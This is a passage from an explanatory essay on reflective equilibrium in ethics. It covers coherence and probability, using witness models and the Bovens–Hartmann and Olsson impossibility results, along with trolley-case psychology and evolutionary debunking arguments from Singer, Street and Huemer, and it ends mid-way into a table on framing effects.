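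He could also ask winter-born people about their lives. In a 2007 study of social disadvantage, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provided services to them, then revised their theory in response. The interviewees had not formed their views to fit the philosophers' principles, so they could reveal mistakes the philosophers might have missed by examining only their own beliefs. Alice Baderin prefers to collect the public's judgments about particular cases, but not the public's theories. She argues that philosophers' judgments about cases are seldom independent of the principles those judgments are meant to test.

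Testimony is strongest as evidence of what a practice does to people. A servant can tell Tobias that obeying him is humiliating, which he might never have guessed. Her authority is less obvious on whether the humiliation is unjust, and if she grew up worshipping the same gods, she may say she deserves it. Tobias also has to decide how much weight to give her answer. Baderin allows philosophers to reject the public's judgments, though she thinks that someone who persistently does so isn't seriously using the method.

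Well-supported non-moral beliefs come closest to playing the role of observation, because many of them rest on observation. If Tobias thinks that winter-born people need masters because they can't plan ahead, a test of planning could prove him wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also credits David Brink's 1989 book with the point that coherentists rely on second-order beliefs about which of their other beliefs are reliable, and support these second-order beliefs with wider theories. They play much the same role as the principles about spontaneous beliefs in BonJour's requirement.

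Second-order beliefs could help with a theology whose content nobody can test. Suppose Tobias finds letters showing that summer-born landowners invented his scriptures to keep their servants obedient. He already believes that documents forged for gain are a poor guide to the truth, so he has reason to distrust the theology even though no observation contradicts it. He could reply that the gods guided the forgers, but to be consistent he would have to explain why he doesn't excuse other forgeries the same way.

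Second-order beliefs can also be mistaken. Kauppinen and Hirvelä give the example of someone who prefers one job candidate to another out of prejudice. If this person doesn't believe they are prejudiced, the preference may fit perfectly with everything else they believe. Facts about the causes of a judgment can discredit it only when combined with moral beliefs. Psychologists can show that physical distance affects how wrong an act seems, but this effect is a distortion only if distance is morally irrelevant, which is itself a moral belief. Observation can therefore correct a moral belief when that belief depends on a factual claim, or when the person already accepts a standard that the belief's history fails to meet. Martin's belief in random killing might meet neither condition.

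### What moral truth is

How serious this problem is depends on what would make a moral judgment mistaken. Brink is a moral realist, and in *A Coherentist Moral Epistemology*, a chapter of his 1989 book, he asks how anyone could know moral facts. He holds that reflective equilibrium can provide evidence of them. On a realist view it can provide only evidence, because Tobias could complete the process and still be wrong about the winter-born.

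Other defenders make claims about justification that leave this possibility open. Sayre-McCord argues that beliefs become better justified as a person approaches wide reflective equilibrium. DePaul, in his dissertation *Intuitionism, Reliability and Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that only this method leads to rational moral beliefs, but doesn't try to guarantee that the method leads to truth. Even if both are right, Tobias's being justified in a mistaken belief would not help his servants.

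Constructivists hold that moral truth is what suitable reflection would endorse. In the version that Kauppinen and Hirvelä attribute to Sharon Street, torture is wrong because the belief that it is wrong belongs to a coherent set of moral beliefs. Coherence makes the beliefs true, so it needs no further connection with truth. Kauppinen and Hirvelä object that torture seems wrong whatever anyone believes, and that on this view it could be wrong for one person and not for another. Tobias's case shows why this is a problem. If his moral beliefs are fully coherent, then it is true, relative to those beliefs, that the winter-born owe him obedience.

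A constructivist can avoid this result by requiring more of reflection, perhaps that Tobias know all the relevant facts, consider every serious argument, and give equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. Coherence alone would then not make his views correct. The requirement of equal weight would probably rule out his theology's ranking of people, but Tobias could fairly ask why he should accept it. A constructivist who calls him mistaken on these grounds therefore has to defend the standards of reflection.

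Reflection may also not lead to a single view. McPherson points out that the order in which people encounter arguments can affect what they conclude, and he cites experiments in which the order of thought experiments changed people's moral judgments. Even ten arguments can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders. If some orders would lead Tobias to keep his theology and others would lead him to abandon it, a realist can say that some of them lead him away from the truth. Someone who defines moral truth as the result of Tobias's reflection has to say that there are several truths for him, or none.

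Rawls, often called a constructivist, did not define moral truth as whatever people accept in reflective equilibrium, and in 1974 he set the question of moral truth aside. *A Theory of Justice* calls considered judgments in reflective equilibrium "a definite if limited class of facts" for testing principles, but McPherson argues that this passage describes how to study moral conceptions, not what makes moral claims true. In his 1980 lectures, *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory*, Rawls went further and said that there are no moral facts apart from the procedure for constructing principles of justice. That procedure is a hypothetical agreement among people who don't know their own place in society. Reflective equilibrium is a separate test of whether Rawls has described the agreement acceptably. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he claimed only a limited objectivity for political purposes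 and called his principles reasonable rather than true.

Scanlon is a realist about reasons. He thinks claims about what people have reason to do can be true whatever anyone believes, and that reflective equilibrium is a way to discover such truths rather than create them. He also thinks that, unlike rain, these truths don't act on us, so we should expect to learn about them by careful thought, much as mathematicians learn about sets. His account of right and wrong is closer to constructivism. He holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. The winter-born seem to have an excellent reason to reject Tobias's ranking, since it deprives them of their freedom. Tobias would answer that the gods' decree outweighs their objection. On Scanlon's view, there is a fact about whether Tobias is right, and Tobias could reflect with great care and still get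 it wrong.

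## Witnesses who agree: when coherence makes beliefs more probable

Tobias's beliefs would fit together just as well if his gods did not exist, so their fit is no evidence for the gods. Criminal investigators, however, often treat fit as good evidence. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson 2002) gives an example in which one dubious witness says that John was at the scene of a robbery, another that he has a gun, and a third that he paid a large sum into his bank account soon afterwards. We might not believe any of them alone, but together they make a strong case against John.

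In *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946), the philosopher C. I. Lewis tried to justify our trust in memory by comparing memories to unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasoned that there are so many possible false stories that witnesses who aren't telling the truth will rarely tell the same one. If moral judgments are like Lewis's witnesses, a principle that many of them support is probably right, even if each judgment is unreliable.

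### The witness model

Suppose one of ten guests stole a painting, and each guest is equally likely to be the thief. A witness has a 0.2 probability of knowing who did it, and otherwise names a guest at random. How much should we trust the witness?

More generally, suppose there are k equally likely answers and a witness knows the truth with probability r. A guess is right one time in k, so the witness gives the right answer with probability a = r + (1 − r)/k and any particular wrong answer with probability b = (1 − r)/k. In this example, a is 0.28 and b is 0.08. If one witness names Smith, the probability that Smith is the thief rises from 10 percent to 28 percent.

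A second witness, who hasn't spoken to the first, also names Smith. If Smith is guilty, the probability that both name him is a², or 0.0784. If a particular other guest is guilty, it is b², or 0.0064, and there are nine other guests. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the witnesses are right is

a² / (a² + (k − 1)b²) = 0.0784 / (0.0784 + 0.0576) ≈ 0.58.

A third independent witness who names Smith would raise the figure to 83 percent, and a fourth would raise it to 94 percent. *The Impossibility of Coherence* (Olsson 2005) uses an equivalent formula. The result changes a great deal if the witnesses know nothing, if one copies the other, or if guessers favour one suspect, such as the butler. In the last two rows below, the butler is one of the ten guests.

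| Witnesses | Probability after one names a suspect | Probability after two name the same suspect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each knows with probability 0.2, otherwise guesses evenly | 28% | 58% |
| Both always guess | 10% | 10% |
| The second copies the first | 28% | 28% |
| Guessers name the butler half the time, and the witnesses name the butler | 14% | 20% |
| Guessers name the butler half the time, and the witnesses name someone else | 38% | 77% |

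### Why the witnesses need some credibility

Lewis insisted that each report must have a little credibility of its own. BonJour, while he was still a coherentist, thought Lewis's own example proved that independent witnesses who agreed closely enough would be credible even if none had been credible alone. Michael Huemer showed in 1997 that Lewis was right if independence has its standard meaning in probability theory, and Olsson later gave a more general proof.

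The reason is easiest to see in terms of odds. The odds that Smith is guilty start at one to nine, and each independent witness who names him multiplies them by a/b. When r is 0.2, a/b is 3.5. When r is 0, a/b is 1, so the odds stay the same however many witnesses name him. Two witnesses who are purely guessing will sometimes agree, but they agree on an innocent guest nine times as often as on the thief. BonJour's view is probably tempting because we are seldom certain that a witness is worthless. If we think the witness might know the answer, r is already above zero.

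The model therefore supports Brandt's demand that moral judgments have initial credibility before coherence can help. The demand is modest in one way, because any positive r suffices given enough independent judgments. But r measures how often a judgment is right because the person has detected the truth. Ellis and McBrayer point out that a judgment seems true to the person who makes it, but this doesn't show that r is above zero.

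Lewis also thought that nobody needs to know how credible the reports are, as long as they have some credibility. Olsson objects that the final probability depends on how much they have. Suppose twelve independent witnesses name Smith. If r is 0.2, he is almost certainly guilty, but if r is 0.01, the probability is only about 26 percent, and it would take 46 witnesses to pass 90 percent. Nobody knows the value of r for moral judgments, so even a dozen judgments that agree could be overwhelming evidence or very little.

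### Copying and popular mistakes

Lewis saw that agreement is worthless if the witnesses "fudged their stories into agreement". The standard way to exclude this is to require conditional independence, which means that once we know whether a claim is true, learning that one witness asserted it doesn't change the probability that the other will. Honest witnesses to the same event can satisfy this condition even though they usually agree, because their agreement comes only from what each of them saw. A witness who repeats another's answer violates the condition and adds no evidence. Olsson notes that if one witness slightly influences another, the effect of their agreement is weaker but doesn't disappear.

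Witnesses can also agree on a mistake without meeting. The model assumes that guesses spread evenly over the ten guests. Olsson and Shogenji (2004), in *Can we trust our memories?*, conclude that the strong connection Lewis needed between agreement and probability depends on the Principle of Indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely when we have no reason to favour one. If people who know nothing tend to blame the butler, two witnesses who name him raise the probability of his guilt to only 20 percent, but two who name someone else raise the probability of that person's guilt to 77 percent, because few guessers would choose that name.

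Something similar applies to moral judgments. If nearly everyone in Tobias's village grows up hearing that the winter-born owe obedience, two villagers' agreement that they do is weak evidence. Agreement is better evidence when two villagers who have never discussed the matter both conclude that the winter-born owe nothing, but only if they have some ability to detect moral truth and no shared reason for reaching that conclusion.

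### From single judgments to principles

A principle covers many cases, so a person can test it against many judgments. Suppose Anna wants to know whether distance by itself reduces the duty to help. She considers nine pairs of emergencies that differ only in how far away they are, and judges for each pair whether distance matters. She then adopts the principle that matches most of her judgments. Assume that the correct answer is the same for all nine pairs.

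The principle is right whenever at least five of the nine judgments are. If each judgment is right 70 percent of the time and her mistakes are independent, the probability that exactly five are right is 126 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3⁴, or about 17 percent. Adding the probabilities of six, seven, eight and nine brings the total to about 90 percent.

| How often each judgment is right | Majority of 9 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
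| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 90% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 27% | 15% |

The top row describes scattered error, most of which the principle corrects. In the bottom row, a systematic influence, such as the fading of sympathy with distance, makes each judgment wrong more often than right. Before she reflected, Anna would have judged a given case correctly 40 percent of the time. If she follows her new principle, she has only a 27 percent chance of being right, and considering more cases lowers that chance further.

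Anna can't tell which row she is in from the pattern of her judgments. Someone who is right 30 percent of the time produces unanimous sets of nine exactly as often as someone who is right 70 percent of the time, which is about 4 percent of the time. The same is true of every other split between majority and minority. To tell which row she is in, she needs other information, such as the psychological findings about sympathy that made her doubt her fourth judgment.

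The figure of 90 percent also depends on the judgments being independent, and moral judgments are often far from independent. Nine judgments by one person share a temperament, an upbringing and perhaps a mood, so they may be more like one witness answering nine times. Asking other people helps less if they learned their morals from the same parents, teachers and books. Suppose that half the time a single shared influence settles all nine judgments, and that this influence is right 70 percent of the time. The majority is then right about 80 percent of the time.

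Independence also fails when a principle has shaped the judgments that people use to test it. Baderin thinks this often happens with philosophers. Rawls's 1951 conditions exclude only judgments that people reach by deliberately applying a principle, but people can also apply one without noticing.

Reflective equilibrium adds a difficulty because it tells people to revise their judgments until the judgments agree. If Anna's nine judgments split five to four, the five are right 70 percent of the time, no more often than a single judgment. She revises the other four to fit her principle, and now all nine agree. Nine independent judgments that agreed from the start would make the principle more than 99.9 percent likely to be right. Anna's revised judgments don't, because she changed four of them to get the agreement. Any good independent reasons she had for changing them would count, but the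 resulting agreement adds nothing. An account of how well a principle fits a person's judgments should therefore include how well it fitted them before any revision.

Disagreement among judgments is more informative in this respect. If two of Anna's judgments contradict each other, at least one is wrong, no matter where they came from or how reliable she is.

### Can more coherence mean less probability?

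Peter Klein and Ted Warfield raised a different objection in *What Price Coherence?* (1994). In their example, which Olsson retells, a detective has good evidence that a man named Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness says she saw him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin, whom the witness mistook for him. Adding the twin makes the detective's beliefs more coherent. Yet adding a belief can't make the whole set more probable, because the new belief also has to be true. Klein and Warfield concluded that coherence doesn't lead to truth.

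Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson replied in 2002 that this comparison leaves out the evidence that came with the new belief. Suppose that before hearing about the twin, the detective gave the original beliefs a 20 percent chance of all being true. New evidence makes the twin's existence 95 percent likely, and if the twin exists, the original beliefs are 90 percent likely to all be true. The longer list, which includes the twin, is now about 86 percent likely to be true. The shorter list is at least as probable on the same evidence, but the longer list is now much more probable than the shorter one was before the evidence arrived.

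The reply works only because the detective found evidence for the twin. Inventing the twin to remove the conflict would make the story more coherent but less likely to be true as a whole. The same applies to the doctrines Tobias adds to his theology and to the background theories that Daniels's independence constraint excludes.

### The impossibility results

Perhaps more coherent beliefs are at least more likely to be true when everything else is equal. Two theorems count against even this, although both allow the coherentist independent sources with some credibility. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published the first in 2003. As Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, explain, it shows that four assumptions can't all be true:

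- Coherence can belong to a set of several claims, and not just to the fit between one claim and what we already believe.
- For any two sets of claims, one is more coherent than the other or they are equally coherent.
- How coherent a set is depends only on the probabilities of its claims, alone and in combination.
- If other things are equal, we should be more confident in the more coherent set.

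Their proof compares two sets of three claims. Before any witness reports, each set has a 5 percent chance of being entirely true, but the sets differ in how many claims are likely to be false. A separate witness then asserts each claim. In the table below, a better witness is ten times as likely to assert a claim if it is true as if it is false, and a poorer witness only twice as likely.

| | Set A | Set B |
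| --- | --- | --- |
| No claims false | 5% | 5% |
| One false | 30% | 20% |
| Two false | 10% | 70% |
| Three false | 55% | 5% |
| Probability that all are true, after better witnesses report | 61% | 65% |
| Probability that all are true, after poorer witnesses report | 17% | 15% |

Better witnesses seldom make two mistakes, so the main danger is a single false claim, which is more likely in set A. With poorer witnesses, two false claims become a serious possibility, and this is much more likely in set B. A measure that ranks A as more coherent therefore fails when the witnesses are good, and one that ranks B as more coherent fails when they are poor. Bovens and Hartmann think the second assumption is the weakest, because some sets may not be comparable.

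Olsson proved a similar result for two witnesses who give exactly the same report. In his model, each witness is either fully reliable, with probability r, or guessing, and we don't know which. Suppose the witnesses agree on one of two suspects in one case and on one of ten in another. If r is 0.2, they have a 69 percent chance of being right with two suspects and a 58 percent chance with ten. If r is 0.5, the chances are 90 percent with two and 93 percent with ten. A measure of coherence that gives the two agreements different scores will rank them in the wrong order at one of these values of r. A measure can avoid this by giving every full agreement the same score, but then it can't distinguish the two cases.

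The theorems differ in what they hold equal. Bovens and Hartmann compare sets that have the same initial probability of being entirely true. Olsson lets that probability vary, because he thinks it is too closely tied to coherence to count as a separate factor.

Both theorems are consistent with Lewis's basic result, but they are a problem for anyone who uses coherence to compare whole systems of belief. If two people reach different reflective equilibria, we can't assume that the more coherent one is more likely to be true, even if their starting judgments are equally reliable.

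Coherence may still be a useful rough guide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all the established measures, higher coherence usually went with higher probability. In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) propose a new measure that tracks the truth better than its rivals, and argue that coherence is probably our best guide when we lack more direct evidence. We seem to lack such evidence in ethics, but a guide that works well for reports with some connection to the facts may not work for moral judgments that have none.

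### Huemer's replies

In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, Huemer (2011) withdraws his earlier argument against coherentism. He still finds the view implausible but denies that probability theory refutes it. He thinks conditional independence is too strong a requirement. It was meant to exclude copying, and a weaker condition does this: once the first witness has asserted a claim, the second is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false.

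Duddy (2014), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, argues that the proofs against BonJour don't apply to testimonies that agree on incidental details. For example, suppose two strangers each say that a thief was a man, and each is as likely to be lying as telling the truth. If we had no idea beforehand whether the thief was a man or a woman, neither report alone makes a man more likely. But both strangers also say that the thief dropped a green glove. Two liars are unlikely to invent the same detail, so both strangers are probably truthful and the thief was probably a man. The example still relies on each report having some credibility, because even one report makes it far more likely that the thief dropped a green glove.

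Huemer's weaker condition, combined with the usual definition of a witness with no credibility alone, had the awkward implication that if two such witnesses both failed to assert a claim, their silence would be evidence that it was true. He therefore changed the definition. Under the new one, a witness has no credibility alone if the witness's assertion leaves the probability of a claim unchanged *when the other witness does not also assert it*.

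Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false. In 100 cases where it is true, both witnesses assert it in 40, each asserts it alone in 20, and neither does in 20. In 100 cases where it is false, both assert it in 10, each asserts it alone in 20, and neither does in 50. If both assert the claim, its probability rises to 80 percent, and if only one does, its probability stays at 50 percent. This satisfies all of Huemer's conditions. But if the first witness has asserted the claim and we have not yet asked the second, its probability has already risen to 67 percent, because the claim is true in 60 of the 90 cases where the first witness asserts it.

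This happens whatever numbers we choose. The probability rises if the second witness agrees and stays where it started if not, so its average must be higher than the starting point. Huemer's witnesses have some credibility in the sense that Lewis required. Huemer could correctly answer that the rise comes entirely from the prospect of agreement, but a moral judgment with no connection to the truth wouldn't offer that prospect.

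His objection to the third assumption in Bovens and Hartmann's list is more convincing. If two witnesses independently assert a claim, they support each other, while one witness who asserts it twice adds no support the second time. The contents are the same in both cases, so either coherence depends on more than content, or coherence doesn't always add support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the concern that the first option gives up one of the clearest ideas about coherence, that it concerns how well the contents of reports fit together. For moral judgments, the first option seems right, since we can't tell how much support their fit provides without knowing where they came from.

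Huemer also questions which factors the theorems hold equal. He would compare only sets whose corresponding claims are equally probable before anyone reports on them. This rules out comparing sets A and B, whose claims have average initial probabilities of about 28 percent and 42 percent, respectively. Other philosophers make related proposals. Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, describes plausible alternatives to Bovens and Hartmann's conditions that avoid their result.

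Huemer says that nobody can prove the theorem once his condition is in place, but the same reversal is possible with four claims. Suppose the chances of zero, one, two, three and four false claims are 10, 20, 1, 69 and 0 percent in one set, and 10, 11, 49, 0 and 30 percent in another. If the claims within each set are equally probable, every claim in both sets has an initial probability of about 43 percent. The second set is more likely to be entirely true with the better witnesses (86 percent versus 83), but the first set is more likely to be entirely true with the poorer ones (35 percent versus 34). Further conditions could exclude this example too, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that philosophers who hold enough things equal risk making coherence lead to truth by definition.

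### Starting probabilities

Every calculation so far began with a probability, such as the 10 percent chance that Smith was the thief. Bayesians call this a prior and revise it by Bayes' theorem as evidence arrives. Priors resemble the starting judgments in reflective equilibrium, since both are what a person brings to the process. Kelly and McGrath point out that people with different priors need not converge, even if they revise them perfectly.

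People who start with different probabilities often converge as they learn the same evidence. Suppose two people give a claim probabilities of 90 percent and 1 percent, and then learn four independent facts, each ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Their probabilities rise to about 99.999 percent and 99 percent. But if a third person starts at zero, the same evidence has no effect, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. If Martin assigns zero probability to the claim that random killing is always wrong, no evidence can change his mind, even if he applies Bayes' theorem correctly for the rest of his life.

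Wide reflective equilibrium rules out this kind of certainty because it keeps every judgment open to revision, but a judgment that is open to revision can still take a lot of evidence to change. If Martin starts at one in a billion, he will need nine facts of that strength just to reach even odds. People may also give a principle no probability because they have never thought of it. Wide reflection requires them to consider rival principles, so they may discover the missing one, but Bayes' theorem doesn't determine what probability they should then give it.

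Convergence also requires people to roughly agree about what the evidence supports. Suppose Tobias and a neighbour are both undecided about whether the winter-born deserve their position, and they see a servant weep after a beating. The neighbour thinks such tears are twice as likely if the arrangement is unjust. Tobias has learned from his scriptures that the winter-born weep when they recognise a just correction, so he thinks the tears are twice as likely if it is just. If both treat each such scene as independent evidence, then after five of them the neighbour is 97 percent sure the arrangement is unjust and Tobias is 97 percent sure it is just.

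## The footbridge case and judgments shaped by evolution

Anna could not tell from the pattern of her judgments whether a shared influence had biased them, so she needed to know where they came from. Two imaginary cases have prompted much of the research on where moral judgments come from. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and you can save them only by diverting it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, you can save the five only by pushing a very large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people would divert the trolley but would not push the stranger, although each act kills one to save five.

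Philosophers first looked for a principle that would justify both judgments. One candidate is that we must not use a person merely as a means to save others. The stranger's body stops the trolley, while the person on the side track plays no part in the rescue. But suppose the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley would still kill them if a large man lying on the loop didn't stop it. Diverting the trolley then uses him as a means, yet most people still approve. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, reports that other proposed principles have met similar counterexamples. He prefers to ask why people make these judgments.

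### Greene's experiments

Joshua Greene and his colleagues suspected that emotion explained why people judge the footbridge and switch cases differently. In 2001 they published two brain-scanning experiments, each with nine participants, who judged sixty dilemmas. In the "personal" moral dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, someone directly inflicts serious harm on a person. The "impersonal" ones included the switch case and whether to keep money from a lost wallet. The rest had nothing to do with morality. According to Singer, the researchers predicted that personal dilemmas would produce more activity in brain areas associated with emotion, and that people who approved of acts like pushing the stranger would answer more slowly because they had to overcome an emotional reaction. The results matched both predictions.

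The finding about response times has not held up. In 2009, Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the difference came from a few dilemmas in which nearly everyone quickly rejected the proposed act. Greene accepted this, but he had better evidence from a 2008 experiment, in which a distracting second task slowed people who approved of harming one person to save more, but not those who disapproved. The brain scans show that emotional areas were more active during personal dilemmas, but not that emotion caused the judgments. *Against Reflective Equilibrium?*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, points to evidence that feelings play at most a limited role.

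A larger study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), asked about 1,400 academics to rate actions in trolley cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Pushing someone in front of the trolley averaged 5.3, and diverting the trolley averaged 3.7. Using a lever to drop someone through a trapdoor into its path, which uses the person as a means but involves no physical contact, averaged 4.5, halfway between the two. Physical contact therefore seems to explain only about half of the difference. The other half may reflect the distinction between using a person as a means and killing someone as a side effect.

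### Singer's argument

Singer offers an evolutionary explanation. For most of our history, people lived in small groups and could attack one another only at close range, by hitting, pushing, strangling or using a stick or stone. We evolved an immediate emotional reaction to violence of this kind. Killing by throwing a switch became possible only in the last century or two, too recently to affect inherited reactions. Singer argues that it doesn't matter morally whether people could have killed in a certain way a million years ago, and concludes that we should push the stranger as well as divert the trolley.

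This explanation has trouble accounting for the trapdoor results. People judge opening the trapdoor with a lever to be worse than diverting the trolley, even though nobody did either a million years ago.

*Against Reflective Equilibrium?* reconstructs a broader argument that Greene proposed in 2014. According to this argument, quick moral reactions sacrifice some accuracy for speed. They work well enough in situations for which evolution, culture or experience has prepared us, but predictably go wrong in unfamiliar ones. Reflective equilibrium turns these reactions into general principles, much as Aristotelian physics generalised everyday expectations about moving objects. The argument applies to the trapdoor case, but it doesn't favour Singer's conclusion, because the switch case is just as unfamiliar and our approval of diverting the trolley is therefore also suspect.

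### What wide reflection can do with the explanation

Suppose Anna makes the usual judgments. In narrow reflective equilibrium, she could adopt the principle that we may redirect a threat towards fewer people but may not kill anyone by physical force. This principle fits her judgments about the switch, footbridge and loop cases, so she can stop. An account of how humans evolved doesn't contradict any of her moral beliefs, and the narrow version gives her no other reason to consider it.

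In wide reflective equilibrium, she has to consider Singer's explanation as a background theory. If Singer is right, she would recoil from pushing the stranger whether or not it was wrong, so her reaction is weaker evidence than it seemed. The theory also satisfies Daniels's independence constraint, because the facts about early human life don't depend on her view of the footbridge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which draws on Folke Tersman, she could stop counting judgments with this kind of origin as considered judgments, or admit them at first and revise them during reflection. Either way, she may give up a judgment that fitted her principle perfectly.

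Rawls allowed for something similar in the first edition of *A Theory of Justice*. He wrote, in a passage quoted in *Practical Equilibrium* (Eggleston 2010), that people may want to change their judgments once they see the principles behind them, even if the principles fit those judgments perfectly. Anna might see her rule about physical force written down and find it silly. But she would then be relying on another moral judgment, that physical force doesn't in itself make a killing worse.

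Singer's argument also depends on that judgment, and he acknowledges that Greene's data can't prove any moral view. Someone who thinks it is especially wrong to lay hands on a person could accept the whole evolutionary explanation and say that evolution happened to make us sensitive to a real wrong. If the footbridge judgment is a mistake, Anna can correct it through wide reflection by combining a scientific theory with a moral judgment she already accepts.

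### Whether the method is empty

Singer does not think this rescues reflective equilibrium. He rejects the comparison between moral judgments and scientific data. Scientists can't discard observations at will, because their theories have to explain them. A moral theory has to establish what we ought to do, and Singer thinks the best one might contradict all our ordinary judgments. He doesn't object to a version of the method wide enough to allow this, but he calls it "close to vacuous". The judgments a theory is supposed to match could be revised so freely that they would hardly constrain it. Raz made much the same complaint about the wide method.

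Scanlon largely accepts this charge, but he denies that the method is empty, because it still has rules. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that nobody may treat a class of judgments as justified before reflection begins or leave out a class of considered judgments. All of them must start on "a level playing field". A utilitarian who ignored every judgment about particular cases from the start would therefore break these rules. Singer can distrust such judgments without breaking the rules, because he gives arguments for doing so.

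Scanlon's answer shows that the method rules something out, but another objection remains. McPherson points out that we want a method partly to settle disputes about how much weight to give judgments about cases. Reflective equilibrium lets both sides present their arguments but doesn't settle the dispute. This also limits how much credit the method deserves for correcting errors. It requires Anna to consider evidence about where her judgments came from, but psychologists have to find that evidence, and she has to decide what it implies.

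### If evolution distorted every judgment

Singer attacks some evolved judgments and relies on others to do it. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, develops a more general argument, aimed at the view that truths about value don't depend on our attitudes. The part that concerns reflection has six steps:

1. Natural selection strongly influenced our basic tendencies to value some things over others, and these tendencies influenced our moral judgments.
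2. It favoured tendencies that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those tendencies matched any moral truth.
3. So if moral truth is independent of our attitudes, most of our moral judgments are probably wrong, unless evolution happened to push us towards the truth.
4. When we reflect, we can test moral judgments only against other moral judgments, together with non-moral facts.
5. The judgments we use as tests came under the same influence.
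6. So reflection doesn't bring us closer to moral truth.

In support of the first step, Street asks us to imagine that we had evolved more like lions, whose males often kill cubs that aren't their own. We would probably have very different moral views about killing other people's children. She compares relying on evolved values to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. A defender of reflection may answer that reason can correct our course, but Street denies that we have any independent way to do this. Reflection uses some of our moral judgments to assess the rest, so she likens it to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. If she is right, consulting more judgments would make people more confident but not more accurate, because the judgments would share a systematic error.

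A realist could reject the second step and say that our ancestors survived partly because they could recognise moral truths. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation. Parents who felt they had to protect their children left more descendants, and would have done so whether or not the feeling was correct.

She gives up realism rather than concluding that reflection is useless, and constructivism is one of the alternatives she describes. A constructivist can say that a man who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if he would abandon that judgment in reflective equilibrium. Reflection can then correct him by the standard of his other values. But if the judgment survives reflection, on this view it isn't a mistake, which is why the constructivist's answer to Tobias was so uncomfortable.

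### Whether some judgments escape

One reply to these arguments is that critics of moral judgments have to rely on other moral judgments. *Revisionary Intuitionism* (Huemer 2008) makes this point about Singer's earlier argument that distance is irrelevant to our duties. It also applies to the trolley cases, where Singer relies on the judgment that five deaths are worse than one. Singer denies that this judgment is a product of evolution, arguing that selection gave us no general love of humanity. His argument is plausible for the idea that everyone counts equally. But the judgment also assumes that a person's death is bad, which is much closer to what we would expect selection to favour. If an evolutionary origin were enough to discredit a judgment, Singer would lose part of his own argument.

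This reply doesn't refute Street, who could say that Singer's preferred judgments are contaminated too. A realist who argues that evolution clearly led us towards the truth, since our children's lives really are valuable, is assuming the truth of an evolved judgment in order to defend it. Street's argument gives a realist a reason to trust all such judgments less, but it can't identify any particular one as false.

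Her conclusion also depends on how many of our moral judgments are distorted. Huemer thinks reflection could succeed even if two thirds of them were wrong. He imagines a detective who separately questions six witnesses to a robbery. Two of them report the same licence plate, and the other four each report a different one. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the two who agree are probably right, for the reason Lewis gave. Correct moral judgments might likewise form the largest coherent group.

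Huemer's example works because the mistakes are scattered, but mistakes that come from evolution may share a cause. Street uses effects on reproduction to explain why we believe that we should favour our children, return favours and punish people who harm us, and these beliefs fit together well.

Huemer's better reply is that evidence can undermine a moral judgment without supporting the opposite judgment. If someone learns that upbringing or evolution produced their belief that incest is always wrong, they have reason to doubt it but no reason to think incest is permissible. This evidence is not itself a moral judgment, so Street's worry about contaminated tools doesn't apply to it. We can also predict which judgments a known bias will favour. Evolution should favour judgments that helped our ancestors reproduce, and self-interest favours judgments that benefit the person making them, as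 it did for slaveholders. Huemer would give more weight to judgments that don't fit these patterns.

If there are enough such judgments, Street's fifth step fails and reflection has better starting points. But we can't use Huemer's test to determine which of the remaining judgments are true. The test also counts against some judgments that hardly anyone would give up. The belief that a child's death is terrible surely helped our ancestors reproduce, but we don't usually take that as a reason to doubt it.

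Huemer expects abstract judgments to be more reliable than judgments about particular cases. Our ancestors probably did little abstract reasoning, and most people have weaker feelings about general principles than about killing a baby. But people may accept a principle after thinking only of typical examples. For instance, there are counterexamples to the plausible principle that if one event caused another, the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose two assassins shoot at the same man, and one bullet arrives first and kills him. That shot caused his death, but without it the other bullet would have killed him. In ethics, we usually find such counterexamples by consulting our judgments about cases, so discounting those judgments makes it harder to notice when a principle is too simple.

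He has particular confidence in formal judgments, which constrain moral views without calling anything good or bad. One says that if a first option is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, the first must also be better than the third. Another says that two cases can't differ morally if they are alike in every other respect. Evolution may well have distorted these judgments less, but they resolve few moral questions. Pushing a man and diverting a trolley differ in physical contact, so the rule about identical cases doesn't determine whether we should judge them alike. Someone who reversed all their judgments about what is better and worse would still satisfy the rule about ranking. Anna can use formal judgments to find conflicts among her views, but she needs other moral judgments to decide which view to change.

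### Whether expertise and reflection remove known biases

The rule about identical cases does apply when people judge the same choice differently because of its wording. Suppose a disease will kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone but otherwise saves nobody. We could also say that 600 people will die under the first programme. The choice is the same, but people are more willing to gamble when the description mentions deaths.

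Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether philosophers resist this framing effect. They compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The table below shows how many chose the gamble in the first such scenario they saw.

| | Description mentions deaths | Description mentions lives saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
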